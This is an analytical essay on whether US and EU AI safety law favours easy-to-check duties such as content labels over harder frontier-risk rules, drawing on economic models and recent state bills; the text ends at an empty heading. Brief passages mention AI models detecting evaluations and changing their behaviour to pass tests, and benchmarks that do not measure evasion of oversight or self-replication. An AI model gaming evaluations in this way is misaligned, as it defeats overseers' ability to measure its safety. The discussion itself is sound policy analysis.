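# Regulating the technically easy first: is there a streetlight effect in AI safety law?

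## The streetlight effect and how to test for it in law

The streetlight effect is the habit of searching for something where it is easy to look rather than where it is likely to be. Social scientists use the phrase for a bias in research. In debates about artificial intelligence, critics use it to accuse lawmakers of imposing duties that are easy to carry out and check, such as labels on AI-generated pictures, while putting off duties aimed at the gravest dangers. Some defenders of the laws answer that lawmakers should begin with feasible duties, and others that labels deal with the more urgent harms. Nobody can judge between these positions until the accusation is stated in a way that could be shown to be false.

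### The man under the lamp

O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced the joke behind the phrase to a column about political bosses in the Boston Herald of May 24, 1924. In that version, a police officer finds a man on his hands and knees in Copley Square around midnight. The man has lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue but is searching the square because "the light's better up here." A scouting magazine printed a sober version in 1932. By 1945, a joke dictionary that O'Toole also found had a version with the drunk, the policeman and the lamppost. In later tellings, the man is usually looking for his keys.

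The philosopher Abraham Kaplan introduced the joke to the study of research in a 1964 book on method in the behavioral sciences, calling it "the principle of the drunkard's search." Kaplan thought that searching this way spoiled much of the work in those sciences. The linguist Noam Chomsky has told the same joke to make nearly the opposite point, that scientists look where the light is because they can't look anywhere else. Both readings fit regulators, who may be foolish to address only the technically easy problems or may have no way to address the others.

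Sensible people can also end up searching only under the streetlight. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) model several people choosing among projects of unknown value over two rounds. After the first round, everyone sees what the chosen projects were worth, and anyone may switch to the best of them. Revealing at the outset that one project has a middling value can discourage people from trying the others. Each person does better to stick with the known project whenever the likely loss from trying an unknown one in the first round outweighs the likely gain from having something better for the second.

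A hypothetical example shows how the trap works. Suppose there are five projects, each of which yields 0 with probability 0.6, 5 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.2, and everyone knows that one of them yields 5. Someone who sticks with that project gets 10 over two rounds. Someone who explores alone can expect 3 in the first round and 6 in the second (a 10 if lucky, otherwise the known 5), for a total of 9, so everyone sticks with the known project. If nobody had known any of the values, a large enough group would have spread out over all five projects, found a 10 about two times in three, and averaged about 11 each. The group does worse with the knowledge, even though each person chooses reasonably, because nobody takes into account the information their own attempt would have given the others.

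People in an online experiment behaved much as the model predicts. When the experimenters revealed a middling option, the chance of finding the best outcome fell by 56 percent, though group earnings fell by only 5 percent. Revealing a poor option made no significant difference. Hoelzemann and colleagues then studied genetic research on 3,864 diseases. Where scientists had found a promising but second-rate gene before 2000, a major breakthrough afterward was 16 percentage points less likely than where the early finds were poor. To test whether the early finds caused this difference, they used the fact that genes humans share with laboratory mice are cheaper to study, so researchers tend to reach them first. Competition between researchers weakened the effect but did not remove it.

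Like these searchers, legislatures can copy each other freely, so a tolerable law in one state gives the next less reason to try something untested. But a legislature can pass more than one law, so a rule on labels displaces a rule on safety only if the two compete for the same time, staff or votes. The gene study makes a streetlight effect in law plausible, but it can't show that one exists.

### What the duties are, and what makes them easy

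US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for people who write such laws (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026). The bills have little in common except that they concern AI. Many deal with content labels, which tell people that AI made or altered a picture, recording or text. A label may be a visible notice or a watermark, which is a signal built into the content that a detector can find. Other bills deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The fear with these models is catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale, including through people losing control of AI. Another worry is AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks and act on the world with little supervision, for example by writing and running code.

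Laws also differ in whether they impose disclosure duties or substantive ones. A disclosure duty requires a company to label, publish or report something but leaves the underlying conduct up to the company. A substantive duty requires the company to reach a level of safety, pass a check, or refrain from an act. California's AI Transparency Act addresses deception through a disclosure duty, requiring developers of generative models to provide watermarking and other information about where content came from. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act also deals with synthetic media, but it imposes a substantive duty, requiring platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent once someone notifies them.

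California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, addresses catastrophic risk from frontier models largely by requiring disclosure. A substantive duty aimed at the same risk might forbid a company to release a model that fails a set safety test. So we need to ask both which risks a body of AI law addresses first and which kinds of duty it uses, since a legislature could do well on one and badly on the other.

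"Easy" also needs to be broken down. A duty may be cheap for companies to comply with, cheap for outsiders to check, or free of political opposition, and it can have one of these properties without the others. *Building technology to drive AI governance*, an essay by a researcher at Transluce, an organization that builds tools for evaluating AI, gives examples from older fields. Cheaper pasteurization lowered the cost of compliance and made safe milk the ordinary product, and mandatory standards followed. Oil and gas operations leaked large amounts of methane, and checking became cheaper when infrared imaging made individual leaks measurable from space. The European Union then required satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels. For fuel economy, the chassis dynamometer, a machine that simulates road resistance, gave regulators a repeatable measurement but did not make economical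 cars cheaper to design.

A duty can also be cheap to comply with but hard to check. A ban on training a model with one particular collection of texts might cost a company almost nothing to obey, but an outsider would struggle to confirm that it had. An easy duty, then, is cheap both to comply with and to check, and a hard duty is costly to comply with or difficult to verify from outside. Political popularity is a separate matter, so an easy duty can be unpopular. Virginia's legislature passed a bill against discrimination by automated systems, similar to an earlier Colorado law, but the governor vetoed it. The veto by itself is no evidence about whether companies could have complied or inspectors could have checked.

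Checking AI agents takes a lot of labor. *Building technology to drive AI governance* reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, often spends person-months on a single set of tests, partly because people must do the same tasks for comparison and partly because someone has to read through the results to see why an agent failed. The essay concludes that regulators are held back by a lack of instruments as well as a lack of political will. Its author is at Transluce, which makes such instruments, and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the point about METR's labor does not depend on it.

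How hard a duty is to check also depends on whom it binds. Ordinary enforcement needs a defendant whom a court can identify and reach, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out, and foreign adversaries, anonymous users and autonomous AI systems all fail that condition. A government can sometimes regulate chip makers or companies that rent out computing power instead, because there are few of them. Such rules are less precise, since a chip supplier knows little about what a customer's model will do. A danger that looks impossible to police at one point in the supply chain may be possible, though difficult, to police at another, so a claim that a duty was too hard to check should specify the point.

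### Empty laws and spoiled measures

The streetlight charge differs from the common complaint that a weak law is "symbolic," though the two can sound alike. Fernández Blanco (2025), in *Symbolic Legislation, Efficacy, Effectiveness and Legislative Error*, calls a law predominantly symbolic when it works badly and a secondary meaning, some value that part of the community prizes, has become more important than what the text prescribes. For example, thirteen US states had bans on sex between men until 2003. People broke them constantly and prosecutors almost never used them, yet many groups defended them for what they expressed. On this account, a law can be more or less symbolic, and deceit need not be involved, since legislators may pass a law in earnest and see it become a symbol after it fails.

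A law passed under the streetlight may have none of these defects. Even if every developer watermarked every picture, officials checked, and fewer people were fooled, the law would still address the wrong problem if there were a greater, preventable harm elsewhere. Fernández Blanco separates efficacy, which means that people comply with a law or officials apply it, from effectiveness, which means that it brings about the result expected of it. Easy duties will tend to do well on efficacy, which can be mistaken for success. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes how this happens in AI regulation based on risk categories, where documents, audits and certificates multiply and people infer from them that the risk is under control.

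Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops working well once it becomes a target. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* illustrates it with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognized an emissions test and changed how the car ran during it. The regulators were measuring what they cared about, the car's exhaust, and the company spoiled the measurement. The streetlight effect occurs earlier, in the choice of what to measure.

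The two problems can pull a lawmaker in opposite directions. AI models can sometimes detect that they are being evaluated, and according to Issues in Science and Technology, they may come to adapt their behavior to the test without any engineer intending it. A legislature that takes on a technically harder problem and bases a duty on a safety test may find after a few years that models pass the test but are no safer. This risk is a good reason to discount the value of a technically difficult duty, by an amount that has to be calculated.

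### When a hard duty is worth having

Choosing the best value for money can look exactly like the streetlight effect to an outside observer. Suppose a duty is worth *pR* − *C*, where *p* is the chance that companies keep it, *R* is the harm avoided if they do, and *C* is the combined cost of complying and checking, which is incurred whether or not the duty works. The following figures are invented.

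Duty A is a labeling rule. It prevents little harm (*R* = 2), but it costs little (*C* = 0.5) and companies nearly always comply (*p* = 0.95), so it is worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.4. Duty B is a safety requirement for powerful models. It would prevent ten times as much harm (*R* = 20) at twice the cost (*C* = 1), but it is so hard to check that companies comply only one time in five (*p* = 0.2). It is still worth 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3, more than twice as much as Duty A.

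B stays ahead as long as *p* exceeds 0.12, because 20*p* − 1 is then greater than 1.4. Being hard to check justifies passing B over only if it lowers *p* to below 0.12, and someone has to estimate *p* to know whether it does.

The estimate of *R* matters just as much, and it is much less certain for catastrophic risk. An *R* of 20 might stand for a 1 percent chance of a loss of 2,000. If the true chance is half a percent, *R* is 10, B is worth only 1, and A ranks higher. People who agree about how well inspectors can check a model may therefore rank the two duties differently without either side showing a streetlight effect.

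A tight budget also narrows the gap between A and B. A avoids 3.8 units of harm per unit of cost and B avoids 4, so a small change in any of the figures would reverse their order. If the legislature can afford both, it should adopt both and gain 4.4, assuming that neither interferes with the other.

A lawmaker caught by the streetlight effect chooses A after considering *p* and *C* but not *R*. A careful lawmaker who has estimated all three may also choose A. Both would then pass the same statute, so a reader can't tell from its text which of them wrote it.

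### A three-part test

The charge of a streetlight effect holds against a legislature if lawmakers passed over a duty because it was hard to observe, and if that duty was feasible at the time and would have prevented more harm than the one they adopted. Showing that a law is easy and a danger is large is therefore not enough to establish the charge.

Evidence on harm is thin. Tech Policy Press' *The denominator problem in AI governance* points out that a count of AI incidents means little without the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened. If reports double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, or twice as many systems may be in use. Incident counts help little with catastrophes, because the duty is meant to prevent the first one. The comparison has to rest on forecasts and on reasoning about how harm could occur. A critic who accepted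 only incident counts would repeat the streetlight effect by relying on what is easy to measure, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that too high a standard of evidence can delay the rules that bring more transparency. Published rankings of AI governance are no substitute for evidence on harm. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* notes that most of them count laws and strategies; the OECD's index combines 28 indicators of policy implementation and capacity and does not track effects.

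Feasibility depends on the technology available when a law is written. It would be unfair to blame a legislature for not limiting methane leaks at each site before infrared imaging existed. To be feasible, a duty must also survive in court. Federal judges blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because the laws were so broad that they could chill protected speech such as parody, so a rule on a familiar harm can fail this part of the test for reasons unrelated to technology.

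Causation is the hardest part to establish, because a gap between easy duties and hard ones fits several explanations. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) describe a case that looks like a streetlight effect but may not be one. They interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council and read 49 governance documents from 19 states. In North Carolina, duties that make the state's own AI systems visible to the state are in effect, while AI-specific procedures for a resident to challenge a decision and have it corrected remain advisory. Agencies must notify people whom AI may affect, but no resident can invoke that duty. Gaikwad and colleagues attribute the gap partly to divided authority and limited capacity, neither of which is a difficulty of observation.

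Timing is one way to tell the explanations apart. If a duty stalled for years and advanced soon after checking compliance became cheap, as happened with methane, it was probably delayed because compliance was hard to observe. If the duty remains stalled after checking becomes cheap, opposition or cost is the more likely cause. A legislature may also have postponed the hard duty on purpose, as the second step of a plan. A real plan includes someone responsible, a date, and a named statute, budget line or agency rule that will make the later duty binding. North Carolina's roadmap gives owners and dates for its steps, which are scheduled for 2026 and 2027, so within about a year it should be clear whether the state was sequencing its duties or putting them off.

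## The view that AI law follows what is easy to measure

Critics can argue that AI law follows what is easy to measure without supposing that any lawmaker is lazy or dishonest. On this view, researchers gather most of their evidence on harms that are easy to measure, and lawmakers act where they have evidence. Companies accept duties that cost them little and fight the others, so the cheap ones survive negotiation. Once a law is in force, companies put their effort into whatever officials check. Together these steps would leave catastrophic risk weakly regulated, with too little work on safety. But some steps rest on much better evidence than others, and the last is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies accept duties that cost them little and fight the rest.

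### Evidence gathers where measuring is easy

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, the machine learning researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a policy based only on existing evidence will neglect some problems simply because they are hard to study. One of their examples is bias in language models. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make hateful statements about a group of people, but the model still links groups with certain words and ideas in subtler ways. These links are harder to spot, so someone who counted only hateful statements would conclude that developers had solved the problem.

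Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, are similarly skewed in what they cover. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the hazards listed in the code of practice for the EU AI Act. On average, 61.6 percent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2 percent concerned unreliable performance. No questions concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

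That zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the questions came from general tests such as MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects. Such questions can't be expected to show whether a model can copy itself. More specialized tests exist. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents an index that uses existing safety benchmarks to rate models on loss of control, among other risks. It also points out that EU law names the risks a company must assess but not the tests that count as evidence, and that companies usually choose their benchmarks internally. The difficulty has therefore shifted from creating tests to agreeing on which ones to trust.

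Harms that have already happened also attract more attention than harms that have not. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before its tenth flight killed the crew in 1986. The earlier successes helped engineers discount safety warnings. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on every flight would complete nine flights about 39 percent of the time (0.9 to the ninth power). With a yearly risk of one in a hundred, ten years without a disaster are about 90 percent likely. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a rare disaster can't happen, and lawmakers who wait for the record to change will act after the disaster.

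The legal scholar Noam Kolt makes a similar point about lawmakers themselves in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024). Kolt argues that people generally overlook rare, extreme events, and that conventional risk analysis encourages officials to dismiss whatever seems improbable or is hard to quantify. The market will not make up for this neglect, because the harm would fall on many people who could not easily trace it to a developer. Kolt wants officials to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, especially where nobody can assign them probabilities.

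However, Kolt's account of the law is out of date. It covers proposals up to 2023, including a draft of the EU AI Act that excused makers of general-purpose models if they instructed users to avoid high-risk uses. The final Act requires makers to adversarially test general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk," meaning severe harms that could spread across the EU, and to reduce those risks.

### Waiting for proof

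Biased evidence leads to biased law only if lawmakers require evidence before they act, as some have. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test some of their models for safety, and wrote that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science." Members of Congress had told him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

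Casper and colleagues suspect that calls for evidence sometimes serve the interests of the people making them. They set quotations from the AI debate beside a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco and a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and challenge readers to tell them apart. They also report that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had industry affiliations that the article did not list, and that one of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research.

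The historical comparison is weaker than it seems. By 1965 the evidence against smoking was already strong, and the tobacco industry's problem was that people could see the harm. That kind of delay comes from denial, and better instruments would not have prevented it. The ozone layer is a closer match, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led them to look for it. Even so, in all these cases the people asking for more proof turned out to be wrong. Nobody has compiled a matching list of cases in which waiting spared the public a bad law, so we can't use the precedents to estimate how often a call for evidence is a stalling tactic.

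After the veto, California passed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It covers the risk that a frontier model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. No such incident had occurred, but lawmakers addressed the risk anyway, mainly by requiring companies to publish and report information. The lack of evidence seems to have affected which duties they imposed more than which risks they addressed.

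### What companies accept

Industry's behavior is another possible explanation for that choice. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047 to oppose the bill, as ANSA's *OpenAI opposes California AI bill* (2024) reported on the 23rd. Three days later, Tong's *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content* (2024) described a letter from the company backing AB 3211, a bill to label AI-generated content that the state Assembly had already passed by 62 votes to 0. SB 1047 was less popular with AI firms, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules*, though Elon Musk supported it. The two bills differed in cost, in the risk they addressed and in how easily anyone could check compliance, so OpenAI's preference does not show which difference mattered.

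New York is more informative because the same law changed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version the following March. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions. The original banned companies from deploying a frontier model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required annual independent audits. The amended law drops both provisions but requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. During the negotiations, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) cited a person familiar with them who said incident reporting had also been removed, but the amended law kept it.

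A ban on unreasonable risk would have been hard to check, so its removal fits the streetlight charge, but the other cuts don't. New York dropped audits and protections for employees who report dangers, though both make a company's conduct easier to observe. It also reduced the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and the size of a fine doesn't affect how easy a violation is to observe. Opposition from companies would explain these changes better. The wish to match California, whose definitions New York adopted almost word for word, could account for the lost audits and the smaller fine, but not for the lost employee protections, because California's law has them.

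OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, welcomed the New York law as a step toward a common approach with California's, though technology lobbying groups had criticized the bill earlier, according to the compliance news site GRIP. Companies sometimes support more expensive requirements. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, requiring annual outside audits, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, the Daily Herald reported. The auditors will check whether companies comply with their own published standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. An audit costs more than publishing a document and makes compliance easier to see, but the company still chooses the standards. Four bills are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that companies care about who writes the standard as well as what compliance costs.

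### What measurement does to effort

The last step in the critics' argument is that measuring one thing draws effort away from another. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out when this happens. Their example was a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the tests did not measure.

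Suppose an AI company takes the teacher's place and does two kinds of work, labeling and safety. The regulator can measure labeling effort, with some noise, but cannot measure safety effort. It gives the company a reward, α, for each unit of measured labeling, which can take the form of an avoided fine. The company then labels until one more unit would cost it α. It also does some safety work without a reward, because its staff and customers want it, and stops when another unit would cost more than it is worth to the company.

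A higher α brings more labeling, which in turn changes what safety work costs the company. If both jobs need the same engineers, each hour of labeling makes an hour of safety work more expensive, and the company does less of it. If labeling produces tools that the safety team can use, safety work becomes cheaper and the company does more. The best reward for labeling has to allow for this side effect:

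α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ is the public benefit of one more unit of labeling, and B₂ is the public benefit of one more unit of safety work. C₁₂ is how much a unit of one job raises the cost of the next unit of the other, so it is positive when the jobs compete and negative when they support each other. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each job gets more expensive as the company does more of it. The company's dislike of risk is *r*, and the noise in the measurement is σ². The numerator is the benefit of labeling minus the benefit of the safety work it displaces. The denominator is always positive, so noise shrinks the reward without changing its sign.

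In an invented example, a unit of labeling is worth 1 to the public and a unit of safety work is worth 4. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1, and the measurement is exact. Without any reward, the company does 2 units of each job, for a public benefit of 2 + 8 = 10. The table shows what happens when the regulator introduces a reward of 1, and what the best reward would have been.

| How the jobs affect each other | C₁₂ | Labeling | Safety work | Public benefit | Best reward |
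|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 0.5 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 8.67 | −1 |
| They are independent | 0 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| They support each other | −0.5 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 14 | 3 |

When labeling and safety work compete, the public loses if the regulator rewards labeling, even though labeling is useful and the regulator measures it perfectly. The best reward is negative, but no legislature would fine companies for labeling, so in practice the best policy is to leave it alone. When the two jobs support each other, the regulator should reward labeling three times as strongly as it would if labeling had no effect on safety. Critics who cite the model therefore have to show that the two jobs compete.

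Evidence from nursing homes, where the US government began publishing quality scores in 2002, is mixed. In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that care improved on the measures the government published and got worse on those it did not, as the model predicts when tasks compete. But across 13,683 skilled nursing facilities, unpublished aspects of short-term care improved overall after publication began. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* found that homes respond strongly to a central inspection, but nearly all of the response disappears as soon as the inspectors finish. The resulting ratings still help predict which homes are better.

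The critics' own premise weakens their argument about AI labels. If labeling takes few resources, as they say, it can't take many away from safety work. A company that has installed the required watermark also gains no further legal benefit from building a better one, whereas in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model the reward keeps rising with measured output. Labeling and testing for dangerous capabilities probably occupy different engineers. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend this kind of division, with easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another.

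The money and prestige that come from releasing capable models first draw far more effort away from safety work than a labeling law does, and Kolt blames them for the industry's underinvestment in safety. If easy duties do displace hard ones, they are more likely to do so by taking up legislators' time than engineers' time.

Effort can also shift between companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The developer makes the system safe up to some level, the specialist adds to that, and the two share revenue that rises with the safety of the finished product. A weak legal minimum that binds only the specialist can make the product less safe, because the developer knows the specialist will have to make up any shortfall and so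 does less itself.

A simple version of their model shows how a legal minimum can lower safety. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the two companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no law, each adds 1 unit, so the product reaches 2 and the developer earns 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. If the law requires the specialist's product to reach 1.8 and the developer adds nothing, the specialist has to add all 1.8 units and still makes a small profit (3.6 − 3.24 = 0.36). The developer then earns 3.6 instead of 3, so it chooses to add nothing, and safety falls from 2 to 1.8. Any minimum between 1.5 and 2 has the same effect. Requiring the developer to add at least 1 unit itself brings safety back to 2.

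This is a better argument for the critics than the one about labels. Harm from AI tends to be easiest to see where people use it, such as in a hospital or a hiring office, so a legislature guided by visible harm will tend to regulate there. In the model, that is a mistake unless the law also binds the developer. Real companies may behave differently from those in the model, which treats safety as a single quantity that either company can supply. A developer that sells to hundreds of specialists also has a reputation to protect.

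### Disclosure as a remedy

Casper and colleagues propose 15 aims for regulation. One is labeling AI-generated content, and they describe nine others as simply requiring documentation, on matters such as risk assessments, security measures and procedures for shutting a model down. If lawmakers impose disclosure duties when they avoid harder problems, it seems odd at first that these critics ask for so many.

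They distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about how developers go about their work. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind of rule and a required nutrition label is the second. They think ignorance about a risk can be a reason to postpone a ban, which may turn out to be a mistake, but is a reason to introduce reporting duties sooner, because these reduce the ignorance. On this view, California was wrong to treat a shortage of evidence as a reason to wait, and it would be just as wrong to stop at labels, which yield almost no evidence about catastrophic risk.

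In the multitask model, a regulator can't reward safety work that it can't measure. An honest report on a model's dangers gives the regulator something to measure, whereas a content label on a picture leaves that work invisible. A company also can't report on a risk assessment without carrying one out, so here the measured task and the unmeasured one are likely to support each other.

Unless the law requires such reports, companies have reason not to write them, because lawyers commonly advise businesses against putting dangers in writing that an opponent could use in court. Casper and colleagues expect compulsory documentation to reverse this incentive. If every developer has to describe its precautions and courts can compare them, a careless company's own documents will show that it is careless, so it will want to take better precautions.

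That depends on the reports describing the safety work accurately. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their research. An interview study that Kolt cites concluded that the requirement did little to filter out harmful papers and mostly encouraged researchers to change what they wrote. Similarly, safety reports could become the task that is measured while the safety work itself remains neglected.

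Casper and colleagues anticipate this, so they want authorities to see the full documents and courts to compare them. But when they surveyed seven jurisdictions in February 2025, several had adopted documentation duties and none had given its courts that power. Illinois has since introduced a more limited comparison, in which auditors will check a company's practices against what it has published but not against its competitors' practices.

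## The view that easy duties are the right place to start

People can defend easy duties without believing that labels and published documents are enough. Some argue that a duty nobody can check does little good, even if the danger it addresses is grave. Others argue that officials have to learn about AI before they can regulate it well, or that passing a modest law is better than failing to pass a strict one. A person can accept any of these arguments without the others, and they don't all support the laws that legislatures have passed.

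### Duties that nobody can check

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, written in 2023 by a Stanford-led group (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues), examines four ways of regulating AI: disclosure, registration (filing information with the government), licensing (getting permission before building or releasing a model) and auditing. For each, it assesses whether the technology needed to comply exists and whether the government has the staff and skill to run the scheme. It does not consider whether Congress would pass it.

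US clinical trials show what can happen when enforcement is weak. Sponsors must record their results in a federal database and can face penalties of thousands of dollars a day if they are late. Yet in one sample, almost 55 percent of trials broke the reporting rules, and officials were reluctant to punish anyone. Enforcement can also depend on which inspector visits. Health inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about whether to cite a major violation.

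The clinical trials don't fit this argument well, because a missing result is easy to notice. Evidently, a duty that is easy to check can also fail if nobody wants to enforce it. The inspectors fit the argument better, but their problem was partly fixable. In a randomized trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

Licensing does worst on these criteria when the product is a general-purpose model. Crash tests work because engineers know roughly how cars crash, but nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when it is released. Developers also update models constantly, so a regulator would have to decide which updates need a new license, and a slow decision could delay a fix for a dangerous fault. Licensing can work for AI with a narrow purpose, however. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 500 medical devices that use AI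 by October 2022.

Disclosure looks much easier. An agency can demand whatever information is "material" without understanding how a model works, and lawmakers don't have to agree on much. They could require the police to disclose their use of face recognition just by agreeing that the public should know about it, while a ban would require them to agree that its harms outweigh its benefits.

But Guha and colleagues found that disclosure is harder than it looks. A 2020 executive order required federal agencies to publish lists of their AI uses. At most half of the agencies known to use AI did so, and Customs and Border Protection refused to count its facial scanning as AI. Critics of AI law have held up nutrition labels as a model, but in 1994 Congress's auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 food labels would depend largely on the food industry, because the government did so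 little sampling of its own.

Some disclosure duties are therefore not easy. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety document, but finding out whether it is true may take an inspector, an audit or an employee willing to talk. Both sides of the debate tend to overlook this when they treat disclosure as the easy option.

Guha and colleagues recommended going beyond the easiest measures. They wanted developers to report harmful incidents, as drug companies and airlines do, and outside auditors to check companies' claims. A public body would oversee the auditors, much as one now inspects the firms that audit public companies. Who pays the auditors also matters. In randomized trials, environmental auditors told the truth more often when they were paid with government money instead of by the company they were auditing. New York's amended law includes the recommended incident reports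 but dropped the audits.

They also questioned whether some strict duties are aimed at the right target. They argued that if a chatbot might help someone make a biological weapon, closer supervision of the laboratories that could make the pathogen might do more good than restricting the chatbot. They based this partly on a finding that Wikipedia offered pointers much like those a chatbot had given students in 2023. That comparison provides little evidence about today's far more capable models, but the argument about laboratories doesn't depend on it.

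### Learning before regulating

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) assume, as many critics of easy duties do, that AI may transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and within ten years. They also assume that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, that a technology with major military uses will need some government oversight, and that governments will take years to become capable of providing it. They conclude that governments should hold off on strict rules for now but spend almost without limit on preparing to write and enforce them.

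Under their plan, companies would first publish what is safe to publish and send more sensitive material, such as internal safety test results, to a government agency. The agency would learn to protect and interpret these reports before anything depended on them. Audits would then check whether a company's safety policies are adequate and whether it follows them. Meanwhile the government would hire experts, test models itself and protect employees who report dangers.

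The early steps would place little burden on companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months.

They also give an example of a strict bill that would soon have become outdated. SB 1047, the safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built one of the world's best reasoning models from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency set and update the threshold, which requires a competent agency. The example is a good argument against fixing technical details in a statute, but a weaker one against strict duties, since a legislature could impose a strict duty and leave the threshold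 to the agency.

The plan also differs from what the United States has done. Winter and Bullock regard state transparency laws as a second-best option and think that states generally can't handle the more sensitive reports. The government abandoned the federal reporting rule before it took effect, after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The federal government is still struggling to hire AI experts, and its AI testing center gets roughly a tenth of the funding of its British counterpart. The United States therefore has the part of the plan that informs the public but mostly lacks the part that would train a national regulator.

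Winter and Bullock also don't promise that strict duties will follow. They hope dramatic measures will never be necessary, but want governments to be able to take them if they are. One of their suggestions links the two stages by having a legislature pass a strict rule now that takes effect only after a trigger, such as a model showing a specified dangerous ability. The rule would cost companies little until then. But somebody would have to be able to tell that the trigger had occurred, so a conditional rule still depends on the tests that make strict duties hard to enforce.

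They also consider the objection that a government with more power to regulate will use it too soon. They answer that elected officials should supervise the agencies, and that the powers to receive reports and hire scientists are not easily abused. That seems right for the early steps. It would be less reassuring about an agency that could halt a model's release, which is why they chose not to recommend broader emergency powers.

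### The law that can pass

The law professor Peter Salib (2025) made the political argument in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, while New York's RAISE Act was awaiting the governor's signature. He was replying to writers who agreed that AI could cause disasters but opposed the bills meant to prevent them. They complained that words such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were vague, that the state's attorney general had too few resources and that there might not be enough auditors.

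Salib replied that objections like these apply to almost any law, since all laws contain some vague terms and all regulators have limited budgets. Rejecting a bill in favor of a better one makes sense only if you can describe the better one and have reason to think someone will offer it. In June 2025 there was little reason to expect a better bill from Congress, which was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. (The Senate later removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.) Salib also argued against waiting for a friendlier government, because "Four years is an eternity in the world of AI."

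The bill Salib was defending went beyond easy duties, though. It required developers to take appropriate precautions against unreasonable risks of disaster, and lawmakers later dropped its ban on releasing models that posed such a risk. Salib's reasoning still supports the amended law if the alternative was a veto. But it would also have supported any weaker version that was better than nothing. Opponents have little reason to offer more to legislators who are known to reason this way. The argument is strongest at the end of a negotiation, when the bill can no longer be improved.

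Someone who wants an international ban on superintelligent AI could also support a modest law, mainly for what it may lead to. Requiring companies to publish their safety frameworks probably does little by itself to prevent a catastrophe. But a ban would require governments to know who can build advanced systems, and reporting rules could provide that information. Published test results and protection for whistleblowers would make the public more likely to hear about alarming behavior in time to demand something stronger. Politicians who have voted for one AI law may also find the next one easier to support, or they may decide they have dealt with the problem. Campaigners have limited time, and months of work on a modest bill might be better spent on a strong one, although publicly endorsing a bill that is already moving takes almost no time.

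### How an easy step could lead to a harder one

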